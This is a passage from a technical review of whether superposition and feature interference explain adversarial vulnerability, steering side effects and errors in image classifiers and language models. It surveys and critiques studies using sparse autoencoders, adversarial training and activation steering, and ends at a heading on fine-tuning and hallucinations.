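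The smallest example is the set of three directions at 120 degrees in the synthetic task, where no attack could succeed. For any number of classes in this arrangement, interference cannot change which class has the highest score. If classifiers were vulnerable because of overlap between class vectors, a collapsed network should be safe.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until the classes had collapsed. Standard PGD attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255 can reduce the accuracy of such networks to 0%. When the attacker aimed for a particular class, the attacked image ended up almost exactly where that class's own images were, which the researchers describe as leaping from one corner of the arrangement to another.

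Adversarial training produced the same arrangement, with clean and attacked images forming two matching sets of corners, but with more scatter around each. A fragile network and a robust one can thus have practically the same overlaps between class vectors. Robustness doesn't require this arrangement, since TRADES, another robust training method, produced much less of it.

At different layers of the fragile networks, Su and colleagues also assigned each attacked image to the class with the nearest average activation. This method still classified a significant share of the images correctly in the early layers, but it stopped working in the later ones. The damage therefore builds up through the network, which is where superposition would have to act if it is responsible. Other kinds of amplification would produce the same result.

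### What weight decay does besides compress

The weight-decay result does not rely on the artificial layer, but it has a rival explanation that two of the same researchers helped develop. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose weights are easy to compress, either because a few neurons dominate or because the weight matrices are close to low rank.

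A matrix stretches some input directions more than others, and its singular values are the stretch factors. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared weights. If that sum is fixed, and k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, each of the k is proportional to 1/√k. Reducing k from 29 to 6 would make each about 2.2 times as large, so the matrix would amplify a perturbation along one of those directions about 2.2 times as much. Barsbey and colleagues prove a general version for unequal singular values, and combine the layers into an upper bound on how much a whole network can amplify a perturbation.

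The bound doesn't involve features or their overlaps. The effect reportedly occurs whether the network became compressible through a penalty during training or through its design, and persists under adversarial training. Weight decay also shrinks the weights overall, which has the opposite effect, so its net effect on robustness has to be measured. The number 2.2 is only an illustration, because an effective dimension of 6 in the activations doesn't necessarily mean that the weights have six equal singular values.

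The two explanations predict different attacks. If one or two very sensitive directions dominated, attacks on all pairs of classes would push h along them. Barsbey and colleagues find that compressibility contributes to universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool a network on many images, which is consistent with dominant directions. The overlap formula predicts a different direction for each pair of classes. A correlation of 0.79 in six dimensions suggests that the attacks did depend on the pair, so a single dominant direction is unlikely to explain them. But six roughly equally sensitive directions would explain them well, whether or not features interfered.

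### Similar classes and crowded classes

The class vectors in these experiments overlap both because the layer is too narrow and because some classes look alike. Trucks look like cars, for example, so making a network misclassify a truck as a car would be among the easiest attacks on any network.

Another experiment by Stevinson and colleagues partly separates the two reasons. They took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images, fine-tuned it to nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and then added the narrow layer. The classes were now evenly spaced, in an order that varied randomly between seeds. The consistent arrangement in the other transformers therefore came from their tendency to confuse certain classes, such as cats and dogs, which they placed together.

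This network would be a better subject for the main experiment than the ones trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Its classes still have to overlap, but which classes overlap is arbitrary, and its accuracy is almost perfect at the start. If narrowing the layer made the network much more vulnerable, and if the easiest mistakes followed the random order of the classes in each seed, similarity between classes could not explain the result.

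### Features inside a large model

All of this concerns class vectors, but the superposition hypothesis is mostly about the many unlabelled features inside a network. Stevinson and colleagues made a preliminary attempt to study such features in CLIP, a 12-layer vision transformer trained on images and their captions. They used sparse autoencoders with 49,152 features, 64 for each of the 768 dimensions, and compared 10,000 images with their attacked versions.

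They first checked whether an SAE preserves the attack by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. On clean images, accuracy stayed at 99% in layers 2, 5 and 8 and fell to 86% in layer 11. On attacked images, it rose from 0% to 1–2% in layers 2, 5 and 8 and to 11% in layer 11. The SAE features thus retain most of what makes the attack work. This is a necessary first step, but it doesn't show that overlap between the features matters. Showing that would require predicting from the overlaps which features an attack activates and checking the prediction.

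### Sufficient but not necessary

In their summary for general readers, Stevinson and colleagues say they found "the same fingerprints" in realistic image classifiers as in their controlled models. That is a fair description of the correlation, although some of the match is guaranteed.

The researchers still claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, and they found a counterexample to the claim that it is necessary. They trained a small network to add two whole numbers modulo 113, so that the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 113. The network represents each number by the sines and cosines of a few frequencies, and these features are orthogonal rather than superposed. It answers every unperturbed question correctly, but a perturbation of length 0.17 was enough to change its answer to 0 + 0. The researchers then built an attack by hand, without gradients,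 from waves at the frequencies the network uses, and it succeeded at a length of 0.22. An attack that changed only one input value needed a length of 0.97.

Attacks on this network never worked on networks that had learned other frequencies. After training with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, attacks needed larger perturbations, but the successful ones still exploited the same frequencies. The network is vulnerable because the calculation it performs on its features depends on precise values, so giving every feature its own dimension doesn't remove the weakness.

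## Superposition measured in adversarially trained image classifiers

If interference makes networks vulnerable, a network that has learned to resist attacks should have less of it. Researchers can test this prediction without controlling superposition, by making a network robust through adversarial training and comparing it with an ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis's intuition for the prediction is that ordinary training keeps interference low on average over the training data, while adversarial training has to keep it low on the worst inputs an attacker can find.

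Small synthetic networks mostly behaved this way, but their inputs were the features, so researchers could read every overlap from the weights. In a photograph classifier the features are unknown, so researchers can't count them or measure their overlaps directly. The two main studies of image classifiers both estimate superposition with sparse autoencoders, but they measure different things and reach conflicting conclusions.

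### Reconstruction error as a proxy

Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, a set of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. One network had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training against perturbations of length up to 1, 3 or 5. The researchers trained SAEs on the output of each of the network's four main stages. (They give the widths of these stages as 256 to 2,048 dimensions, but those are the widths of the larger ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-18 has 64 to 512.)

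The main comparison used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each activation vector. Whether k was 8, 16 or 32, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

Gorton and Lewis give three reasons to expect superposition to raise the SAE's reconstruction error. The SAE has more features to learn, more of them are active on each input, and close overlaps between features cause it to represent one strong feature as several or omit weak ones. They standardised each network's activations, so the difference in error isn't just due to scale. They say they can't think of anything other than reduced superposition that would lower the error.

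One possible explanation is that robust networks have simpler activations. Suppose two layers each have 512 orthogonal features in 512 dimensions, so neither has superposition. Each input activates 64 equally strong features in the first layer but only 40 in the second. A perfect SAE limited to 32 active features per input would miss half of the squared length of the activation vector in the first layer and a fifth in the second, even though neither layer has any interference.

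Gorton and Lewis argue that their hypothesis deserves credit for predicting a surprising result, even if someone can explain it another way afterwards. But the result also follows from the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that stops using brittle patterns has fewer features for the SAE to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining ones overlap. The result is still evidence that adversarial training changes the representation in the expected direction. As Shi and colleagues note, the untested alternatives limit what it shows about interference.

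### Active features under attack

If attacks work through interference, they should activate many features at once. Gorton and Lewis counted the active SAE features on 100,000 images before and after two kinds of attack, PGD and Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step fast gradient sign method.

| Layer | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
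| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

PGD nearly triples the number of active features in the last stage, while the one-step attack hardly changes it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD, which takes many steps, is better at exploiting the interference that accumulates in deeper layers.

The one-step attack is a possible problem for this interpretation. It is weaker than PGD, but it fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' classifiers. If it also fooled this network on many images, then the network can make mistakes with almost no extra active features in its last stage. Comparing the active feature counts for successful and failed attacks of each kind would show whether the extra features are related to the errors.

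An SAE may also overcount the features in attacked images. It learned its directions from ordinary activations, and PGD may produce activation vectors quite unlike them. The SAE may then need many directions to approximate such a vector, even if the network doesn't represent that many features. PGD may also lengthen the vector considerably, and an SAE with a fixed threshold for each feature tends to count more features as active when the vector is longer.

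Stevinson and colleagues included random noise as a control in their exploratory work on CLIP. But CLIP still classified 98% of the noisy images correctly, so the noise probably disturbed the activations much less than an attack would. A fairer control would move the last stage's activations as far as an attack does, without pushing them toward a wrong class.

### Effective features

Bereska and colleagues wanted a number that they could compare across networks. They train an SAE on a layer and add up how strongly each of its features is active over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all the features gives the share pᵢ of feature i. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

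F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares of the activation, the effective number of features, F, is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is only 2.6, so weak and rare features count for less. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 SAE features were active on some input, but F was only about 5,600. The measure of superposition is F/m, where m is the number of dimensions in the layer. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than dimensions.

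To validate the method, the researchers trained 100 small synthetic networks that compress 20 features into five dimensions, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated reference values for superposition from the networks' weights, then estimated superposition from SAEs alone. The estimates and the reference values had a correlation of 0.94. An alternative measure based on the size of the SAE's weights failed this test.

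This shows that an SAE can recover the effective number of features in a simple network, but not that F measures interference, because storing more features in a layer with only five dimensions generally means more overlap. In other networks, the number of features and their overlap can vary separately. F is calculated only from activation shares, so rearranging the feature directions would leave it unchanged as long as the SAE still found the same activations.

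Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but F can be smaller than that. They describe a network with 1,000 features, most of them rare, for which F is only 50. If its layer had 100 dimensions, F/m would be 0.5, which would indicate no superposition even though 1,000 directions can't all be orthogonal in 100 dimensions.

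F also depends on the SAE's training settings. In tests on a small logic task, F levelled off as the researchers gave the SAE more features, but only if the penalty on total activation was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the SAE kept splitting features into smaller ones and F kept growing. The researchers therefore recommend comparing only networks measured with the same settings. Even then, the same penalty has less influence on a network with larger activations, because doubling every activation quadruples the squared reconstruction error but only doubles the penalty. Differences in F are therefore hard to interpret unless the networks' activations are on a common scale.

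### Where adversarial training adds features

Bereska and colleagues applied this measure to networks adversarially trained with PGD at several strengths on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied task difficulty by using between two and ten classes. They also varied network size, from eight hidden units to a ResNet-18 twice the usual width.

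| Networks | Effective features after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Three classes | More after mild adversarial training, fewer after strong |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| One hidden layer, 8 units or filters | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| One hidden layer, 512 units or 64 filters | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
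| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, last two stages | Up to four times as many |

The first three rows are for standard-size networks. On Fashion-MNIST, which is harder than MNIST, the results shifted toward fewer features. Narrowing the ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width eliminated the increase in its last stages.

Adversarial training adds features to a network that has plenty of capacity for its task, and the researchers suggest that these added features serve as defences. When capacity is scarce, the network has to drop features instead, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

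The pattern is fairly consistent, but some details don't fit. Networks with two classes sometimes had fewer features than networks with three. The largest reductions came in the first layer of fully connected networks but in the second layer of convolutional ones, and the researchers have no explanation for this difference.

Their statistical summary also makes the increases harder to interpret. For each robust network, it combines counts on clean images with counts on images attacked at the strength used in training. The ordinary network was trained without attacks, so its count comes from clean images alone. Part of an increase could therefore come from the attacked images rather than a change in the network. The clean and attacked counts sometimes differed substantially and sometimes hardly at all.

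For the deeper networks, the summary weights each layer by its number of parameters. About three quarters of a standard ResNet-18's parameters are in its last stage, where the feature count grew most. The conclusion that wide ResNets gain features therefore applies mainly to their last layers. Their early layers lost features, which the weighted summary doesn't show.

### Can both results be right?

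The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is to assume that ImageNet is a hard task for a standard ResNet-18, since it has 1,000 classes and the network's final stage has only 512 dimensions. By Bereska and colleagues' reasoning, adversarial training should then reduce the number of features, as Gorton and Lewis concluded. This explanation requires the effect in the last stages to reverse between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but neither study measured F on both datasets.

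The two measures could also disagree about the same network. F reflects how many different features a layer uses over the whole data set, while the error of a TopK SAE depends heavily on how many it uses at once. Consider two layers with 100 dimensions each:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common features | 200 | 800 |
| Active on each input | 40 | 20 |
| F/m | 2 | 8 |
| Can 32 SAE features cover one input? | No | Yes |

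If adversarial training turned A into B, Bereska and colleagues would report four times as much superposition, while Gorton and Lewis might find a lower reconstruction error and conclude that superposition had fallen. If feature directions are random, ordinary interference has a variance of k/m, which would be half as large in B as in A. An attacker who could adjust every feature would have a gain of √(n/m), which would be twice as large in B. Neither paper's measure is enough on its own to tell whether the network has become safer.

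The SAEs also differ. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs with four times as many features as the layer has dimensions. They penalized total activation and used the same weights for reading and writing each feature. Gorton and Lewis used eight times as many features as dimensions and, for their main result, a fixed number of active features. These choices affect the count and the error. Training both kinds of SAE on the same ordinary and robust networks would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

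### A follow-up in GPT-2

A follow-up in a language model, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026), comes closer to such a comparison. Elimadi continued training seven copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion words and word fragments in the same order, one with ordinary training and six with adversarial training. The attacks changed the vectors that represent the words and left the text itself unchanged. In the most robust copy that passed Elimadi's checks, an attack raised the loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 in the ordinary copy.

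Elimadi trained SAEs with 12,288 features on the 768-dimensional activations entering the eighth layer block, with an average of 32 features active per token. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy. The difference was about 12% on normalised activations, so a change in scale doesn't explain the difference.

The robust copy also used fewer distinct features. In a task where the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant positions in the robust copy, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary copy. Both copies got more than 99% of the test sentences right. In a second task, which involved comparing years, the robust copy used 36% fewer features than the ordinary copy, but this may be because it was worse at the task.

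In this model, the reconstruction error and the number of different features both fell. Bereska and colleagues would expect this if predicting ordinary text is a hard task for a model this small. But the feature counts come from two narrow sets of prompts, and Elimadi did not calculate F.

Elimadi also measured how the variance of the activations is distributed over directions, which doesn't require an SAE. In more robust copies, the variance tended to be more concentrated in a few directions. Elimadi takes this to confirm that the SAE result is not an artefact of SAE training. But it also supports the rival explanation of Gorton and Lewis's result, since concentrated activations can be easier to reconstruct even if superposition hasn't changed.

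Any measure that divides by m has a further problem. If a robust network has fewer features but also uses fewer directions, its features may be just as crowded as before. Stevinson and colleagues' weight-decay experiment showed that training alone can reduce the number of directions a network uses.

### What an increase in features would show

Bereska and colleagues say their results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, though they leave the exact causal connection to future work. If their measure is sound, they have refuted the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. But besides the causal claim, that prediction assumes that adversarial training makes networks robust mainly by removing interference, and that less interference means fewer features.

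The second assumption fails when a layer has more dimensions than features. Bereska and colleagues report F as a ratio to its value in the ordinary network. F could double from 10 to 20 in a layer with 512 units, and each feature could still have its own dimension. The largest increase they report, a quadrupling, may be of this kind. Their SAEs had four features per dimension, so F could never exceed 4m. The ordinary network must then have had an F no larger than m, which by their definition means no superposition. In the robust network, F may have risen above m, or the network may only have used more of the dimensions it already had.

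Even in a crowded layer, a network can become more robust without storing fewer features, because their arrangement also matters. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposes that ordinary training leaves a small mixture of many other directions in each neuron's weights. In this theory, adversarial training removes the mixture and keeps most of what the neuron had learned, without learning new robust features or removing existing brittle ones. An attacker would be able to exploit such a mixture in much the same way as many small overlaps between features. If the theory is right, interference could fall while the number of features stayed the same. This conflicts with Elimadi's explanation, based on small synthetic networks, that adversarial training works by dropping features.

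A network could also have more superposition and interference without becoming more vulnerable, if its earlier layers became less sensitive. If the number of features in an already crowded layer quadruples, the attacker's gain √(n/m) doubles. Halving the sensitivity of the earlier layers, so that a given change to the pixels moves the features half as far, would cancel this increase.

An increase in F is more of a problem for the claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. If most of a network's vulnerability came from crowded features, training it to resist attacks should not normally make them more crowded. A clear rise in F/m above 1 after such training, measured on clean images with comparable SAEs, would suggest that most of the original vulnerability had another cause. Bereska and colleagues' ratios don't establish such a rise.

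A reduction in features would not prove the opposite either, because networks that drop brittle patterns should also have fewer features. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring how features overlap in ordinary and robust networks, and checking whether successful attacks on each network follow those overlaps. Shi and colleagues also call for measuring the representation alongside the outcome of attacks. Bereska and colleagues suggest training one SAE jointly on both networks, which could show whether the robust network has added variants of its old features or replaced them with new ones.

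## Language models: predicting errors and side effects from overlap between features

If interference causes errors on ordinary inputs, a language model should fail more often on questions that require overlapping features. Lu and colleagues tested this by trying to predict which combinations of concepts a model would get wrong, without running the model on those combinations. They call the method adversarial concept search, although it does not involve attacking the model or altering its inputs.

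### A score for overlapping concepts

Suppose a question involves s relevant directions, a₁ to a_s. The researchers' interference score is

score = maxᵢ (1/s) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

For each direction, the formula adds the sizes of its overlaps with the others and divides by s. The score is the largest result. With two directions, the score is half the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them, so vectors 80 degrees apart score 0.09 and vectors 60 degrees apart score 0.25. The formula comes from compressed-sensing guarantees for noisy measurements.

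Lu and colleagues estimate the directions from the model's activations on simpler inputs that each contain one concept. Depending on the task, they use a single activation vector, an average over several inputs, or the set of directions along which the activations vary most.

In the language models, the researchers also centre the vectors by subtracting the average of each cluster. Activations cluster by question type, and the component shared within a cluster can dominate the angle between two vectors. On two-hop questions in Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between the score and a correct answer is −0.210 with centring and +0.178 without it. The sign changes because some question types had both higher raw scores and higher accuracy, which hid the negative relationship within each type. Centring is defensible because a component shared by all questions of one type shifts each readout by a constant,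 which a bias can cancel. But the raw angles between activations did not predict the errors.

The researchers choose which layer to measure by checking predictions on 10% of the data, so the method needs some results on combined questions before it can predict the rest.

### Small transformers and invented commands

SCAN is an artificial task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Lu and colleagues trained transformers with 8 to 64 dimensions on 100,000 examples drawn from 4% to 80% of the distinct commands, then tested them on new combinations.

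Higher scores were associated with more errors in all 13 networks whose accuracy was neither very low nor nearly perfect, with correlations ranging from −0.04 to −0.28. The relationship generally held among commands with the same number of concepts, so command length doesn't explain it. In 11 of the 13 networks, the score also correlated more strongly with errors than the words' frequency or co-occurrence in the training data did.

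It is less clear that a shortage of dimensions produced the overlap. SCAN commands use only 13 different words, so a network with 64 dimensions has room to give each word its own direction. Yet with 4% of the commands in training, the correlation was −0.22 at 64 dimensions and −0.28 at 12. Increasing the dimensions from 12 to 32 raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, but adding more did not raise it further. Training the 64-dimensional network on 80% of the commands instead of 4% raised its accuracy from 79% to 99.9%. The representations of words with similar roles clustered together when training covered few commands and spread out when it covered more. The wide networks' directions probably overlapped because training included too few word combinations for them to learn to separate the words, although the networks also need some dimensions for other information, such as word order.

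Another experiment suggests that the predictive overlaps are not arbitrary. The researchers trained 75 networks on identical data from different random starts and predicted each network's errors with its own scores and with those of the other 74. On average, a network's own scores ranked 42nd from the bottom out of 75, where chance would give 38th. The difference was statistically significant, but another network's scores often worked as well or better. Arbitrary overlaps should have given each network's own scores a much larger advantage.

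The score was weakest on two-word commands. Many errors on these commands were confusions between similar instructions, such as producing three jumps for "jump twice". In that example, the model seems to confuse "twice" with "thrice", which is not in the command, but the score only counts overlaps among concepts in the command. By the earlier calculations, nearly all false readings from interference should concern absent features, so the score may miss much of the interference it is meant to measure.

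### Two-hop questions

A two-hop question is one that can be answered only by first answering another question. To give the birth year of the author of *1984*, a model has to identify George Orwell and then recall 1903. Lu and colleagues used 26 sets of such questions and kept only those for which the model answered both halves correctly when asked separately.

For this example, they run "author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell" separately, record the activation vector at the last token of each, subtract the cluster averages and measure the angle between the resulting vectors. The method predicts that the model will probably answer the combined question correctly if the vectors are nearly orthogonal, and will likely fail if they are closely aligned, in the same or opposite directions.

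To evaluate the predictions, the researchers rank the questions from highest to lowest score. Precision is the share of questions above a cut-off that the model gets wrong, and recall is the share of all its errors that lie above the cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve averages precision over all levels of recall. A random order gives an area equal to the failure rate, and a perfect order gives 1.

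| Test | Model | Failure rate | Precision-recall area | Correlation with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 4% of commands | 12 dimensions | 0.297 | 0.459 | −0.283 |
| SCAN, 4% of commands | 64 dimensions | 0.209 | 0.319 | −0.219 |
| Two-hop questions | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| Two-hop questions | OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Two-hop questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |
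| Facts in Dutch | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 | −0.288 |
| Facts in Korean | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.710 | 0.769 | −0.088 |
| Facts in Chinese | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.587 | 0.650 | −0.081 |

The predictions beat a random order for all three language models on two-hop questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the area is 0.873, about 40% of the way from a random order's score to a perfect score. A random order already scores high because the model fails on 78% of these questions.

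The researchers also sorted the questions into bins by score and, for Llama-3.2-3B, report a correlation of −0.855 between score and the bins' average accuracy. An appendix gives 0.885 for accuracy rising from high-score to low-score bins. The binned correlation is much stronger than the −0.210 for individual questions because averaging removes the variation within each bin. If accuracy rose evenly from 8% to 35% across ten bins, the correlation across bins would be perfect, but the correlation across individual questions would be only about 0.21 in size. Overlap can therefore identify groups of harder questions, but it explains only about 4% of the variance in whether the model answers a particular question correctly.

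In OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the questions with the highest scores were not the hardest. Lu and colleagues suggest that overlap may help in these cases, as it did for "December" and "Christmas" in the small networks described earlier. The score can't distinguish helpful from harmful overlap because it discards the sign and doesn't account for what the model has to compute.

### The same facts in ten languages

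In the third test, the researchers treat recalling a fact in another language as a combination of a fact and a language. To represent the capital of Spain in Spanish, they take the fact's vector from the English question and the language's directions from Spanish web text. They use just enough directions to capture 99% of the squared length of the activations. These directions are orthogonal, so the score is practically the average absolute cosine between the fact's vector and the language's directions.

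That average depends on more than the overlap between the fact and the language. If the language's directions filled the whole layer, every fact would lie entirely within them, and the score would only measure how evenly the fact's vector was spread over them. A set of directions that captures 99% of the activations may be large enough for this spread to affect the score.

The score beat a random order in all ten languages for both Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-7B, although the improvement for Japanese in Llama-2-7B was not statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-14B, it beat a random order in nine languages but not in Chinese, where its area of 0.226 was below the failure rate of 0.237. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, may recall facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-centred fact with a language.

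This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. Llama-3.2-3B also had its weakest correlation in Chinese. They could test the explanation by measuring whether Qwen's representations of the same facts differ more between English and Chinese than between English and the other languages.

Predictions for whole topics were less reliable. In five of the ten languages, accuracy on held-out facts was significantly lower for topics that overlapped more with the language. The correlation was close to zero in Russian and Chinese and slightly positive in Vietnamese.

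### What the angle might be measuring

Predicting failures from the halves alone is a strong test because the score can't simply reflect the model's difficulty with the combined question. The result also holds across several models and tasks. But each vector is a whole activation rather than an isolated feature. The vector for "birth year of George Orwell" contains information about the person, the type of question and the answer the model is about to give. Two vectors may be close because the questions are easy to confuse, and that confusion could cause errors without any superposition.

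Familiarity is another possible explanation, since a model may have less distinct representations of obscure people and also be worse at combining facts about them. Lu and colleagues ruled out simple word frequencies in SCAN, but they point out that the training data of large language models are usually not public. OLMo's training data are public, so researchers could check whether the score still predicts OLMo's errors among people and facts that appear equally often in the data.

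The researchers did not test whether changing an angle would change the errors. Experiments that intervene on features come closer to testing cause and effect, but they mostly measure changes in behaviour rather than errors.

### Steering one meaning and moving another

In activation steering, researchers strengthen or weaken a feature by adding its direction to a model's activations while the model runs. Adding αwᵢ, where α is the strength, changes the readout of another feature j by α(wᵢ·wⱼ). The side effect should therefore be proportional to the overlap between the two directions, and zero if they are orthogonal. Steering feature j with the same strength should change the readout of feature i by the same amount, because wᵢ·wⱼ equals wⱼ·wᵢ.

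Kozlowski and colleagues confirmed this proportionality for word meanings in the experiment that made "winter" both more beautiful and kinder. They moved each of 301 word vectors along one scale of meaning by 35% of the vector's length, then asked the model which of two opposite words it associated more with the altered word. In all three Gemma-3 models they tested, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the shift on another scale grew roughly linearly with the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, this shift averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of scales. Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters showed a similar but weaker pattern.

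These overlaps are too large to have arisen by chance from limited space. Many of the cosines were between 0.1 and 0.3, whereas random directions in 4,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016. The cosines also correlated with the associations in human ratings, at 0.76.

Even this intervention doesn't show that the overlap caused the side effect. A model that represents winter as more beautiful might infer in later layers that winter is kinder, because people write about beautiful things as kind. That association in the text would then produce both the overlap and the inference.

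### Overlap between unrelated features

Side effects between features unrelated in meaning would be better evidence for interference from superposition. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, looked for them in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They used SAEs to find pairs of features whose descriptions had little in common but whose directions overlapped. Steering one feature made words associated with the other more likely, and the effect grew with the overlap, even after they controlled for similarity of meaning.

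Many of the same unlikely pairs appeared in both models. Material derived from these pairs also influenced larger models from other families, but the effects were small and exceeded those of random material for only some categories of words.

Gong and colleagues conclude that these overlaps are not random, and the size of the overlaps supports this. They studied shared pairs with overlaps above 0.4, whereas random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions typically overlap by 0.036. A lack of room doesn't force overlaps close to 0.4. Either training put these features close together for a reason or the SAEs created the overlap, for example by splitting one feature into several.

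The features may also be more related than they look. The researchers asked two language models to find an indirect connection in each of about 459,000 shared pairs, and at least one model found a plausible link in 27.7% of them. In a separate test, a language model compared a strongly overlapping pair with a weakly overlapping pair whose descriptions were equally dissimilar. It judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A language model wrote the descriptions, which may have missed what the features had in common.

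The number of shared pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how many would match by chance, since each SAE has 32,768 features, which form about 537 million pairs. In another experiment, the researchers steered with directions derived from words instead of SAE features. The effects were about ten times larger but hardly depended on the overlap between the features. Overlap therefore predicts side effects when steering with SAE features, but it isn't the only source of them.

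### Side effects that similarity doesn't predict

The simple formula does badly for broader behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or concision, and measured how steering each one affected a list of 67 behaviours. They tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and another language model scored the answers from 1 to 4.

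Steering toward one behaviour had a statistically significant side effect on the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. The cosine between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. When two behaviours affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases, and no symmetric measure of overlap, such as cosine, can predict both effects in such a case. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more, but steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

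This refutes the plain projection formula but not interference in general. If later layers read feature j along a direction rⱼ that differs from wⱼ, steering i changes the readout of j by αwᵢ·rⱼ, while steering j changes the readout of i by αwⱼ·rᵢ. These changes can differ in size and sign. Ong and colleagues made a forecast of this kind by estimating how a steering direction changes as it passes through a few layers, then measuring the overlap between the changed direction and a separate reading direction for each behaviour.

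For behaviours whose steering was held out, the forecast had an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine between steering directions. Repeated measurements on other prompts correlated with the originals at 0.83 to 0.91, so even the better forecast missed most of the pattern. It got the sign right for 68–78% of the largest effects it predicted.

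Random steering directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, around a thirtieth of the median significant side effect. A random direction overlaps slightly with almost every feature, so if small arbitrary overlaps caused the side effects, random steering should have changed the scores more. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance. Some of that trade-off is not interference, because a model that explains more is naturally less concise.

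Overlap is a much better predictor when researchers compare different directions for the same concept. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), predictions based mainly on a direction's cosine with a reference direction correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured steering effects, but the part of a direction orthogonal to the reference sometimes had an effect too.

Orthogonal directions can have side effects on each other, although the simple formula predicts none. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that several orthogonal directions, intended for different traits, all pushed the model toward the same behaviour. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that making steering directions orthogonal reduced interference but did not eliminate it. Its data contained hardly any warm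 answers that were not sycophantic. A model rarely exposed to two traits separately may connect them in later layers even if their directions don't overlap.

### From side effects to lost accuracy

Steering can have side effects that aren't errors. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a set of tests for steering, found the largest side effects in social behaviour and moral judgement, while reasoning was hardly affected. Steering that reduced hallucinations generally had few side effects, although in two smaller models it sometimes caused large changes in political views and implicit bias.

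Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, connect side effects with mistakes more directly. They define collateral damage as the average squared change that steering causes along directions other than the target. If steering changes the activation vector from h to x, the damage is

(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h)

where Σ describes how those other directions are distributed. Since the features are unknown, the researchers estimate Σ from the model's ordinary activations. Changes along directions that the model uses heavily therefore count for more.

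In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as damage increased, with every correlation stronger than −0.9. Stronger steering would increase the damage and could also lower accuracy for other reasons, so the correlations alone don't show that overlap caused the mistakes. A better test would compare changes of equal length that differ only in how much they disturb other features. Even a clear result would be about activations that researchers had deliberately pushed away from their normal values. In everyday errors, any interference would have to come from the features that the input itself activates.

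## Language models: false facts and confused entities

The best evidence that overlap can cause hallucinations comes from experiments in which researchers teach a language model new facts and then test it on old ones. Developers routinely fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Earlier work had found that if those examples contain facts the model doesn't know, it starts to make mistakes about other facts it used to know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes facts the model never learned.

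### Teaching a model new facts

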